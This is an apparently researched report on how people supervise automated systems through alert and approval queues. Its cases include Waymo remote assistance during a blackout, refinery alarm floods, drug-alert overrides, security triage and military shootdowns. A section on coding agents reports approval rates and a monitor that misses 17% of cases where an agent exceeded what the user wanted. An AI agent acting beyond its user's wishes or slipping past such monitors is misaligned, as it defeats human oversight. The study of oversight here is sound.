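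Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, so the car stops, waits its turn and crosses. But the cars sometimes asked an agent to confirm that crossing was safe. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its service and that they had worked well in smaller outages. In this outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and so many requests arrived close together that a backlog formed. Some answers came late, which added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service in the area, directed its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

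A city committee examined the failure at a hearing on 2 March 2026. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that over 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. This figure may count some cars more than once, because it is about half of the whole fleet of 3,000 that Waymo reported two months later. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve a car by hand, and emergency workers moved at least two cars. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout.

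The surge also slowed Waymo's hotline for emergency workers, the people best placed to identify the most harmful obstructions. Officials said that in one case the company took almost an hour to respond.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suspected that a shortage of agents was only part of the problem. He wrote that companies in this industry have inadequate systems for assessing, ranking and assigning requests when there are too many, which can lengthen delays even more than a lack of staff would. He labelled this as speculation about the blackout. He also noticed in pictures that some robotaxis were blocking others. If five cars are stuck in a line, answering the fifth first doesn't help, because it can't move until the four in front do. A ranking that scores each car separately would miss this, so the first car's score should include the benefit of freeing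 the others.

Smith also considers what a car does while it waits for an answer. If it keeps moving safely or gets out of the way, a late answer does little harm. If it stops in a traffic lane where a human driver would not, he argues, it arguably belongs in a lower category of automation. In the fan-out model, such a car has almost no neglect time at a dark junction, however long it can drive alone on a normal day.

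### When every car needs help at once

Staffing for average demand fails when requests are correlated, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars and 20 agents in a city, each car sends one request an hour, and each answer takes 30 seconds. The agents can answer 40 requests a minute, but only about 17 arrive on average, so they are busy 42% of the time. If the requests are unrelated, more than 40 will arrive in the same minute only about once every five years.

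Then the power fails and the traffic lights go out. Each of the 600 cars still on the road now needs an agent's confirmation at a junction after every five minutes of driving. To avoid a queue, the agents would have to answer 120 requests a minute, but they can answer only 40. Each car therefore gets one answer every 15 minutes. It drives for five minutes and then waits at a junction for ten, so about 400 of the 600 cars are standing still at any moment.

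Doubling the staff to 40 agents would still leave about 200 cars stopped. It would be more effective to change the software so that each car needs a confirmation only once every 20 minutes of driving. Demand would fall to 30 requests a minute, which the original 20 agents could handle.

Waymo's first response was similar. It began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It also told the hearing that it had trained more of its hotline staff and created a triage system for ranking operational problems. The software change reduces the number of requests. Triage only changes their order, so in the example, with 400 cars waiting, it could get an ambulance's route cleared first but would not shorten the average wait.

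The example leaves out that Waymo's agents return to a general pool after each answer, so people who would otherwise be helping cars in Phoenix could help during a blackout in San Francisco. The backlog in December formed despite this, and sharing agents would help much less if a faulty software update caused cars in every city to send requests at once.

In the road-works experiment, people missed more requests when more cars needed help at once, and a blackout creates the same problem across a company's whole fleet. At the hearing, Waymo declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic, what its ratio of remote operators to cars was, or when it would increase its capacity. City officials therefore could not check whether it had enough staff for another blackout.

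### One wrong answer about a school bus

Remote agents' prompt answers can also be wrong. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated a case in which a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that was loading students and had its stop sign extended. The car had relied on incorrect information from a remote agent, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

A wrong answer to a question about a bus at the side of the road could kill a child, while a wrong answer about a parked van might only delay a passenger by two minutes. Only the question about the bus is consequential by the definition used for the wildfire watch, but it probably looks much like the other questions an agent answers in a shift.

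The ratio of cars to agents has little effect on the risk that an agent answers a request wrongly. If a fleet sends 10,000 requests a day and agents answer one in 1,000 wrongly, there are ten wrong answers a day. Doubling the staff would shorten the cars' waits, but there would still be about ten wrong answers unless the agents had been making mistakes because they were rushed. It would be more useful to have a second agent check the few requests that involve children, emergency workers or railway crossings. If these made up 1% of requests, the second check would add only about 1% to the agents' work. It would not catch every mistake, because a blurred picture could mislead both agents.

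All seven companies assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. This is plausible when an agent suggests a path and a cyclist rides into it, because the car's own sensors can detect the cyclist. In one video that Waymo cites, a car delays taking a suggested route for this reason. But when a car sends a question about the meaning of a scene, its software is already uncertain, so it may have little basis for rejecting the answer.

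Markey's office asks whether the agent held a US driving licence and whether the agent had seen an outdated picture because of a slow connection. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and need a local licence rather than a US one. A slow connection seems a less likely explanation, since a school bus usually keeps its stop sign out for much longer than a quarter of a second.

### California's response

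San Francisco had another jam on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to the city's fireworks celebrations. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported that dozens of Waymo cars became stranded in the traffic afterwards, and that some ran out of power and needed towing. Extra remote agents could have done little for a car with an empty battery. Waymo would have needed to keep cars away from the area or have people nearby to move them.

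Mayor Daniel Lurie then asked the state for stricter rules. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), his letter cited reports that the manual overrides for public-safety workers "did not work as designed" on 4 July. He wanted a working override, more information from companies before and after major events, and proof that their systems can handle large incidents. Waymo replied that it had successfully supported some of the city's biggest events and would keep working with city agencies.

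California had already passed a law, AB 1777, that lets police issue traffic citations to the makers of driverless cars. It also sets rules for emergency geofencing, which tells driverless cars to stay out of a defined area (Asperin, *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'*, 2026). A second law, SB 1246, allows fines of up to $10,000 when a company's cars block emergency workers for more than 30 minutes (International Business Times UK, *California Robotaxi Law 2028*, 2026). A 40-minute delay like the ambulance's would exceed that limit if cars blocked the road throughout. SB 1246's requirements for remote drivers and local support staff take effect in 2028.

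Legislators debating SB 1246 considered setting a minimum ratio of remote staff to cars. One version required at least one remote assistant or driver for every three cars, and a California Legislature analysis describes an amendment that changed this to one for every five. Applied to all 3,000 of Waymo's cars, the first rule would require 1,000 people on duty and the second 600, compared with the 70 Waymo reported. The one-to-three ratio has a precedent in China, where the Ministry of Transport's trial guidelines of December 2023 called for at least one remote safety operator for every three fully driverless taxis.

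Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objects that a fixed ratio doesn't account for how often cars request help and treats remote driving and remote advice as the same job. Both objections are sound. A car that needs ten seconds of help a day doesn't need a third of a person's time, and someone driving a car remotely can't supervise two others at the same time. But a rule based on the average number of requests would have the opposite weakness, because what happened in the blackout could not have been predicted from the average.

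A rule could instead set a standard for the worst hour. CalMatters describes a version of SB 1246 that would require companies to have enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions that might take place at once. This would not ensure that enough staff are free to answer. Regulators could also require a company to simulate a citywide blackout and answer, say, 99% of requests within a minute. The company could pass by hiring more people, sending fewer requests or removing cars from the road.

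The amendments would also require technicians to reach the scene of an incident within 20 minutes at least 90% of the time. For a car with a dead battery, this would matter more than having additional remote agents.

In November 2026, California restricted Waymo for a different reason. Three of its cars had entered a section of Highway 101 that was closed for construction, and another had apparently tried to get round a police vehicle that was slowing the traffic. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that, starting on 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from freeways until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and changes. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) reports that Waymo has since paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets but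 still operates on ordinary streets.

These incidents point to a limit of relying on cars to request help. If a car's software doesn't recognise that a road is closed, nothing prompts it to send a request, and agents who don't monitor the cars can't notice the mistake, so answering requests faster would make no difference. The company could use software to look for patterns across the fleet, such as a car leaving the normal lanes near roadworks, and alert an agent after the first case so that the second and third cars could take another route.

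Waymo's average safety record is nevertheless strong. Nusca reports company figures showing that, over more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But cars that run the same software can have few accidents in ordinary traffic and still all make the same mistake at once in unusual conditions, so it remains necessary to plan for such failures.

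### Delivery drones and Part 108

The US limit of one small drone per person without a waiver comes from Part 107, the rules for most commercial drones. According to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*, the pilot or a network of observers must also keep the drone in sight unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes an exception. Without waivers, the wildfire watch would need 60 pilots, and probably observers on many of the hills.

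Companies that deliver goods by drone depend on individual approvals. By 2026, seven drone operators held Part 135 certificates, which allow air carriers to transport goods for pay, according to the FAA's *Drone Normalization* (2026). The strategy lists waivers for flights beyond the pilot's sight among the agency's achievements, but it gives no figures for how many drones one pilot may supervise. A ratio approved for carrying light parcels on fixed routes over one suburb would, in any case, be a poor guide to how many drones one person could supervise as they search for smoke in strong winds.

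The FAA's proposed Part 108 would replace many of these individual approvals with general rules for flights beyond the pilot's sight. According to CSIS, every company would need flight coordinators to monitor individual flights and operations supervisors to oversee safety as a whole. Neither would need a traditional pilot's certificate. The company would be responsible for training them and for complying with the rules, a responsibility that now rests mainly on the individual pilot.

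This division resembles the one between remote operators and fleet managers for driverless cars, except that a flight coordinator is supposed to monitor flights, while a Waymo agent waits for requests. A coordinator with 43 drones would therefore have a much more demanding job than a Waymo agent does at the same 43 to 1 ratio. Because the company is responsible, it has a reason to measure how many flights its coordinators can follow, but it also has a financial reason to choose a high number.

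The FAA sent the final rule for White House review on 10 July 2026 without making its contents public (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). It was still under review on 3 December, four days before the legal deadline for publishing it (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The final duties of flight coordinators may therefore differ from those in the proposal.

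One disputed part of the proposal could greatly affect their workload. Drones would not have to detect crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position, except in the busiest airspace or over the most densely populated areas. Outside those areas, such aircraft would in many cases have to give way to drones. CSIS objects that population density is a poor measure of the risk of a mid-air collision, since small aircraft may often fly low over sparsely populated land.

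The wildfire watch takes place over that kind of country. If an old crop-duster without a transmitter flew into a valley where 20 drones were searching, the drones might not detect it, and its pilot would be unlikely to see them. Once someone reported the aircraft by radio, the coordinator would have to move all 20 drones at once, which would be practical only with a single group command.

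## Alert and approval queues in service

People worked through queues of machine-generated alerts long before driverless cars began sending them. A refinery operator monitors several units of the plant from a console while automatic controllers hold temperatures, pressures and flows steady. When a reading leaves its normal range, an alarm sounds and a new entry appears on a list. Network security analysts get similar warnings, as do doctors when they prescribe drugs, and programmers now approve or refuse actions that software agents propose. In all four jobs, most items need little or no action, but a few matter a great deal.

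### How many alarms an operator should receive

Two documents provide the usual limits for refineries and chemical plants. EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), known as EEMUA 191, comes from an association of companies that own and run industrial plants. The International Society of Automation (ISA) publishes the other, a US standard called ISA-18.2. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) brings their targets together:

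| Measure for one operator's console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Largest number in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |
| Shares of low, medium and high priority | About 80%, 15% and 5% | Far from these shares |

An alarm flood is a period in which alarms arrive faster than the operator can deal with them. It typically starts when more than ten arrive in ten minutes and ends when fewer than five do.

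The target of one alarm every ten minutes is based on the Safety Centre's estimate that an operator needs ten minutes on average to assess the situation, correct it and see the reading start to recover. Taken literally, this means a utilisation of 100%, so the target can only work if many alarms take less than ten minutes.

The recommended priority shares keep high-priority alarms rare. At the target rate, an operator receives 144 alarms a day, of which about seven are high priority. If there are many more than seven, the Safety Centre concludes that either the plant is grossly unsafe or someone has assigned the priorities wrongly. It is easy to set priorities too high, because engineers don't want to be responsible for labelling a dangerous condition "low". Hills compared a company's alarms with the standards in a dissertation and found that high-priority alarms averaged five to six times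 the recommended share. At 144 alarms a day, that would be about 40 high-priority alarms instead of seven.

An alarm also has to require a response. Britain's Health and Safety Executive says in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that every alarm should have a defined response and come early enough for the operator to carry it out. IChemE (2021) therefore advises against alarms for normal events such as "pump stopped". A message that needs no action still takes time to read, and it gets the operator used to ignoring alarms. The Safety Centre warns that operators who receive too many alarms stop believing them.

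By this test, a notice that a wildfire drone has landed to recharge belongs in a log. A warning that a relay will lose a fire crew's radio link in ten minutes is an alarm, because the operator can send another relay. The numerical limits are harder to apply to drones. The 60 drones send 70 requests an hour, or nearly 12 every ten minutes, which would count as a continuous alarm flood in a refinery. But each request takes only 30 seconds, and the Safety Centre says other industries have to adjust the benchmarks to their own work.

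### Milford Haven and Toledo

On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people. Lightning had disturbed the plant that morning, and staff faced a barrage of alarms for the five hours before the explosion. A valve was shut but the control system showed it as open, so liquid built up in a vessel. The operators had no display showing an overview of the process.

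HSE's investigation report, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, found that two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, an average of one every 2.4 seconds. If they had split the alarms evenly and taken only ten seconds to read and acknowledge each one, each operator would have needed about 23 minutes, before correcting any faults.

EEMUA 191 and ISA-18.2, which came later, did not prevent a similar alarm flood in Ohio. *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024), by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), covers a fire that killed two employees on 20 September 2022. After a series of upsets, naphtha, a flammable liquid, overflowed into a fuel gas drum. Workers drained the drum onto the ground, and the vapour caught fire.

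The console that covered the drum received 3,712 alarms in the 12 hours before and around the fire. During the last two hours, between 24 and 281 arrived in each ten-minute period. EEMUA 191 describes more than 100 in ten minutes as definitely excessive and very likely to make operators abandon the alarm system.

The drum's high-level alarm, one of the most important, appeared at 6:10 pm in a high-priority colour. An operator did not radio the workers outside until 6:17, just after a second alarm had warned of an even higher level. The console received 55 alarms in those seven minutes. Colour helps an operator choose between ten alarms on a list, but it does little once the operator can no longer read the list.

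Another alarm indicated the source of the liquid by warning of a high flow into the drum from another unit. At 6:30 it sounded 22 times in one minute, but the CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it. The valve that fed the flow stayed open until 7:04, nearly 20 minutes after the fire began.

Repeats like these made up much of the alarm flood. Between 5:30 and 6:45, six alarms accounted for 47% of the 765 activations. The refinery could have reduced the repeats with two simple settings. A deadband keeps an alarm from clearing until the reading has moved well back into the normal range, so a level that hovers around the limit does not set it off repeatedly. A delay makes the software wait a few seconds before it sounds or clears an alarm. CSB concludes that fuller use of such settings would have made the alarms more manageable and that the operators could then have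 stopped the flow.

This may be too optimistic. The 765 alarms came from 203 alarm points. Even if the software had shown each point only once, 27 new lines would have appeared every ten minutes, still well above the flood threshold. Removing duplicates helps most when a single fault repeats, but at Toledo many things were going wrong at once. The CSB suggests that shutting the unit down would probably have given the staff time to find the cause.

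Operators could also hide an alarm temporarily, which engineers call shelving. As one tower filled with naphtha, an operator shelved its two high-level alarms. This made room on the alarm list but removed a reminder that the tower was still filling.

### Good months and terrible days

The Toledo refinery's alarm rates would have looked acceptable in most monthly statistics. In February 2022, its operators averaged 5.7 alarms an hour, and only 0.3% of ten-minute periods had more than ten alarms. The average was 9.5 an hour on the day before the fire and 254.5 an hour on the day of the fire.

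The targets in ISA-18.2 are calculated over at least 30 days. The one per cent limit on time in flood allows about seven hours a month, so a plant could have a seven-hour flood in a single shift every month and still meet the target. CSB asked ISA to add targets for individual floods, such as their length and peak rate. CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025) reports that by May 2025 ISA had agreed and provided a timetable, but had not yet made the change.

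Operators are unreliable even without a flood of alarms. HSE's *Control systems* gives one in ten as the typical assumption for the chance that an operator will fail to take the correct action in a well-designed system. An alarm that depends on a human response can therefore reduce accident risk by about a factor of ten, and by much less during a flood. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* calls for companies to treat alarms that protect against major accidents as a separate class, with extra documentation, training and testing. At Toledo, the drum's alarms and the operator's response to them were a safeguard against this kind of overflow.

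### Why doctors override drug warnings

Hospital software compares each new prescription with the patient's other drugs and warns the doctor about harmful combinations. The doctor can change the prescription or override the warning, and most override it. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, counted 7,098 such alerts at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, in 2020, and doctors overrode 92.2% of them. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* looked only at alerts that the software classed as very severe, and found that doctors at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 such alerts between 2019 and 2021.

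These high override rates include many cases in which doctors said they would follow the advice. In Medina, the most common reason doctors gave for an override was that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%), followed by adjusting the dose as recommended (27.1%). The software counted both as overrides because the doctor still prescribed the drug. The log does not show whether the monitoring took place.

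Many alerts should also be overridden. The teaching hospital's software did not account for facts about the individual patient, such as heart measurements that determine whether a drug combination is dangerous. One pair of blood-thinning drugs caused half of all alerts. When pharmacists reviewed a selection of overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2%. If that rate held for every override, though, they would have recommended changes to about 1,100 prescriptions.

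*Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* reports a similar pattern outside hospitals. About one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. A doctor who made no mistakes would therefore have overridden about 91% of them, almost the same rate as in Medina. But the doctors had not acted in the cases that did justify action, and the researchers could not determine why.

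One possible reason is habit. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that after many false alerts, overriding can become automatic, so that doctors overlook the true ones. This is the prevalence effect again, with the added problem that one click dismisses the warning.

### Tiers and hard stops

A hospital can try to keep doctors from ignoring the most serious warnings by making them look and behave differently from the rest. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic medical centres that used the same service to check for drug interactions. One sorted the alerts into tiers by severity, and the other displayed them all the same way. An alert counted as accepted if the doctor complied with it.

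| Alerts from February 2004 to February 2005 | With tiers | Without tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of alerts | 31,876 | 39,474 |
| All alerts accepted | 29% | 10% |
| Moderately severe alerts accepted | 29% | 10% |
| Most severe alerts accepted | 100% | 34% |

At the hospital with tiers, the most severe alerts were hard stops, which means that the doctor could not order the combination at all. The 100% figure therefore does not measure doctors' judgement. The result for moderately severe alerts is more informative, because doctors at both hospitals could override those.

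At the hospital with tiers, at most one or two alerts in a hundred must have been in the top tier. Doctors accepted every top-tier alert, yet the hospital's overall acceptance rate was the same, to the nearest per cent, as its rate for moderate alerts.

The comparison can't establish whether the tiers caused the difference in the other alerts, because the hospitals had different doctors, patients and ordering software. The doctors at one hospital may have been more inclined to follow advice before anyone introduced tiers. Introducing tiers also changed several things at once. *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a slide about the results, suggests that moderate alerts did better because fewer alerts interrupted the doctors, which a hospital could also achieve without tiers by deleting the trivial alerts. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors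 in the same hospital to different displays.

The study measured whether doctors accepted alerts, not whether patients benefited, so a hospital whose doctors accepted every mistaken alert would have scored very well.

The evidence on hard stops is better, and it shows both a benefit and a risk. Penn Medicine describes a trial of a nearly hard stop on ordering warfarin, a blood thinner, together with a common antibiotic. An alert was counted as successful if the doctor did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. In the group with the stop, 57.2% of alerts succeeded, compared with 13.5% in the control group. After six months, the university's ethics board ended the trial because four patients had received one of the drugs late when they needed it, though none came to harm.

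Four delays among 342 alerts in the two groups is not a high rate, but the trial shows that a safeguard against one kind of error can cause another. Using a hard stop means assuming that the warning is certainly right. The equivalent for an evacuation would be software that prevented an incident commander from refusing an evacuation recommendation, which nobody should want while drones can still mistake sunlight for smoke.

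Labelling an alert as high-severity may have little effect unless the system also stops the user from proceeding. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* describes a study of electronic prescribing in which doctors were only slightly more likely to accept high-severity alerts than moderate or low ones. They were especially likely to override warnings about drugs the patient had already taken, perhaps because they trusted that past experience more than a general rule.

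### Security operations centres

A security operations centre is the team that watches an organisation's computers for intrusions. Detection software raises an alert when, for example, a server runs an unfamiliar program, and an analyst decides whether to close the alert or investigate. Attackers try to make their activity look normal, so a low-priority alert may be the only sign of a serious break-in.

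In *CISA Shares Lessons Learned from an Incident Response Engagement* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency described how attackers spent three weeks inside a federal agency's network before its security team noticed. The detection software had already raised an alert about one of the attackers' tools, but the agency was not reviewing its alerts continuously and missed it, so better detection would not have helped.

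AI can help analysts read the evidence, or it can decide for them which alerts to read, and these uses carry very different risks. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) studied the first use through 3,090 questions that 45 analysts asked a language model over ten months. The analysts mostly asked it to explain technical data, such as an obscure command, or to improve their writing. They asked for a verdict, such as whether an activity was malicious, in only about 4% of the questions. They used the model to understand the original data faster and made the decisions themselves.

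Software that closes alerts before anyone sees them saves more time, but its mistakes are harder to find. Suppose a centre receives 5,000 alerts a day, of which five come from real attacks. An AI system passes 250 to the analysts and closes the other 4,750, and it wrongly closes one real alert in ten. The centre misses a real alert every two days on average.

Random audits would rarely reveal this. Someone who checked 300 of the closed alerts every day would have only about a 3% chance each day of finding a missed attack. The centre could instead stage 50 harmless attacks and count how many of the resulting alerts reach an analyst. If only 45 do, the centre has found the one-in-ten miss rate in a single exercise, at least for the kinds of attack it staged.

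### Approving what software agents do

Programmers now face the same kind of queue. A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code writes and runs programs on the user's computer. By default, it asks permission before actions such as changing files or running most commands. This is management by consent, but in practice users approve 93% of the requests, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026).

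As users gain experience, many stop approving each step and move towards management by exception. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

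The rise in interruptions suggests that the experienced users hadn't simply stopped paying attention. But they may also have given the agent harder tasks, in which more goes wrong, and people who had bad experiences early on may have stopped using it. As with the two hospitals, the groups differ in more than their experience with the agent. The data also don't show whether users interrupted at the right moments, or how many harmful actions went uninterrupted.

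Approving every step limits how many agents one person can run. Suppose an agent works for two minutes between requests and stops while it waits for approval. If the user approves each request after a 15-second glance, the fan-out is 120/15 + 1, or nine agents. If the user takes a minute to read the command and think about what it will do, the fan-out is three, so the easiest way to run more agents is to read each request less carefully.

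Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, wrote in January 2026 that he keeps five sessions going in his terminal and another five to ten in a browser. This is one expert's habit, and it doesn't establish how many agents a person can supervise, since he stated no standard that the work has to meet. A programmer can also test the finished code and discard a bad attempt, so mistakes are often easy to undo. The same agents would need much closer attention if they could delete a company's customer records.

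Anthropic responded to the 93% approval rate by having a second piece of software review the actions and block the dangerous ones. In its tests, this reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of a small set of real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. A 17% miss rate is high for irreversible actions, but it has at least been measured. The 93% approval rate doesn't show how many bad requests the human reviewers missed.

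### When nearly every answer is the same

The doctors in Medina overrode 92% of alerts, and the programmers approved 93% of requests. Both figures are compatible with excellent judgement and with none. Take 1,000 requests from a software agent, 70 of which are harmful, and two imaginary reviewers. One reads everything and makes no mistakes. The other approves 93% of requests without reading them and refuses the rest at random:

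| | Careful reviewer | Inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Good requests approved | 930 of 930 | 865 of 930 |
| Harmful requests approved | 0 of 70 | 65 of 70 |
| Overall approval rate | 93% | 93% |
| Planted harmful requests caught | 50 of 50 | 3 or 4 of 50 |

Only the last row distinguishes the two without anyone re-judging all 1,000 requests. Planted cases are requests mixed in with the real ones whose right answers the organisers already know. If a reviewer catches all 50 planted cases, their true miss rate is probably below 6%. A test of this size can expose an inattentive reviewer, but it isn't enough to certify a reviewer for decisions where a single mistake could kill someone.

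Planted cases make harmful requests more common than they are in normal work. If ten real requests in every 1,000 are harmful and the organisers add 50 more, the harmful share rises from 1% to almost 6%, and because of the prevalence effect the test may overstate how well reviewers catch harmful requests. Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted cases that are cruder than real mistakes. The system also has to stop a planted request from taking effect when someone approves it. On the wildfire watch, a false evacuation recommendation could test the operator, but it must never reach the villagers, and the software should suspend all tests once there is a real fire.

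Other signs are weaker but very easy to collect. If someone approves a 40-line command in one second, they can't have read it. If an incident commander never opens the pictures a recommendation is based on, their approval adds little to the software's conclusion. Speed alone can mislead, though, because an expert may recognise a harmless command at a glance.

A second person can also judge a sample of the decisions, as the pharmacists did with the overrides. This works for real cases and needs no deception, but it finds few errors when errors are rare.

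### Who sets the tiers

The four settings differ in who decides what counts as urgent, and in how easily the person answering can reach the original data:

| Setting | Who sets the priorities | Original data |
|---|---|---|
| Process plant | A team of engineers and other specialists, with operators' advice | Instrument readings on the console, though some may be wrong |
| Hospital | The supplier of the drug database and the hospital | The patient's record, which the alert may not take into account |
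| Security centre | The makers of the detection software and the organisation | Logs of what each computer did, often hard to interpret |
| Coding agent | The developer, with changes by the user | The proposed command or change to a file |

The process industries have the most thorough method. The team records why each alarm exists and how it got its priority, which engineers call rationalisation. The Safety Centre recommends asking operators for their views, since they know which alarms they ignore. The team can also replay the past month's alarms to see how a proposed change would have affected the load. Neither step would be difficult for the wildfire watch.

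At the other extreme, a coding agent's user who turns on automatic approval removes every tier at once, usually because the trivial requests have become tiresome. The developer could prevent some of this by making the agent ask less often about harmless actions, so that users have less reason to switch off the requests about dangerous ones.

The data were easy to reach in all of these settings, but someone still needed time to look at them, and easy access did not guarantee that anyone would. At Toledo, the flow alarm that could have revealed the cause was on the operators' console. The federal agency's software had recorded the intruders' tool. A programmer usually has the whole command on the screen when approving it.

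Priority schemes seem to have worked best where the top tier was small and changed what happened next. A coloured line on a crowded list had too little effect at Toledo, and a hard stop at Penn was too restrictive. For an evacuation recommendation, the software could do something in between. It could hold back routine requests while the commander reads the recommendation and keep it on the screen until someone answers, but leave the commander free to refuse.

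## Accidents and military targeting decisions

Military commanders often have less time to decide than the twelve minutes available for an evacuation decision. On 3 July 1988, the captain of the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes learned that an unidentified aircraft was approaching his ship in the Persian Gulf. Less than four minutes later, he decided to shoot it down, believing it was an Iranian F-14 fighter. The aircraft was an Iran Air Airbus, and all of the roughly 290 people on board died.

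The crew tracked boats, a helicopter, a patrol aircraft and airliners that morning, but one decision caused nearly all the harm. US Patriot missile batteries made two similar mistakes during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

### USS Vincennes

Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks ships and aircraft and shows them on shared displays. Aegis also recorded what each operator's console displayed, so investigators could compare the data with what the crew said and remembered. U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) gives this sequence, in Greenwich Mean Time:

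1. 06:47: The radar detected the aircraft 47 nautical miles away, after it took off from an airfield that airliners and Iranian fighters shared.
2. 06:50: An operator reported a transponder code that Iranian F-14s used, and a colleague labelled the aircraft "F-14" on the large screen.
3. 06:51: The captain told his superior that he would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. The superior agreed but told him to warn it first. An officer called out that it might be an airliner, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge this.
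4. 06:52: The aircraft passed 20 miles without answering the warnings, and the captain held his fire.
5. 06:53: A petty officer began reporting that the aircraft was descending.
6. 06:54: The captain fired. The first missile hit the airliner eight miles from the ship.

The recorded data showed that the airliner climbed steadily and transmitted only a civilian code. The operator had pointed his transponder equipment at the airfield as the airliner took off, and the area it interrogated stayed fixed as the airliner flew away. The military code he received about a minute later probably came from a military aircraft on the runway.

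The reported descent is harder to explain, because the petty officer's own console showed the altitude rising. A Navy medical team suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which someone convinced of an attack unconsciously distorts new information to fit it. The investigators also considered a simpler explanation, that he had confused the aircraft's falling range with its altitude. The captain's air-warfare adviser passed the report on without checking the console in front of him. The large screen the captain was using could not show altitude.

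This was almost the opposite of automation bias. The investigators concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's own data. Instead, he relied on people he trusted while he directed a gun battle with Iranian boats from a ship that had a jammed gun and was turning hard at 30 knots.

Three other crew members also believed the aircraft was descending, but it is unclear whether they reached this conclusion independently. Their agreement may have added confidence without adding evidence, as with the three drones that photographed one roof. One of the crew later remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. The aircraft passed through that altitude only as it fell, 33 seconds after the missile hit.

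A second US warship, USS Sides, was about 18 miles away. Its captain judged that the aircraft was not a threat, and two of his crew identified it as an Iranian airliner. Sides was not in the gun battle, and the aircraft was not heading for it, so its crew had less reason to fear an attack. Still, the comparison suggests that the information available at the time was enough for a correct judgement.

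The superior's agreement was only formally a second approval, because he had no usable live data link and could not check what the captain told him. In an evacuation, a deputy who heard only the commander's summary would be no better placed to catch a mistake.

The US military was judging its own conduct and did not have evidence held by Iran, such as the flight recorder. The general in charge of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs US operations in the Middle East, thought the last report that the aircraft was descending may have been pivotal, but the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted it. The recorded data deserve more weight than either opinion. Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* describes how the data also corrected the first official account, in which the aircraft was diving outside its air corridor.

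### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is a US Army system of radars, software and missiles that defends against aircraft and missiles. On 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot.

| | Vincennes | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system displayed | A climbing aircraft with a civilian code, under an "F-14" label that the crew had added | A missile heading for the battery | An incoming Iraqi missile |
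| Other evidence | Altitude on the consoles; the view from USS Sides | A published return route; a wider air picture that the battery could not receive | Reports from two batteries, both wrong |
| Time to decide | Under four minutes | About one minute | Very little, in the staff's view |
| Who held authority | The captain, with his superior's agreement | The battery crew, in self-defence | A command centre |
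| Main failures named | Stress and unchecked reports | Broad software criteria, training, missing links and codes, a faulty transponder | Batteries and command centre all mistook the aircraft for a missile |

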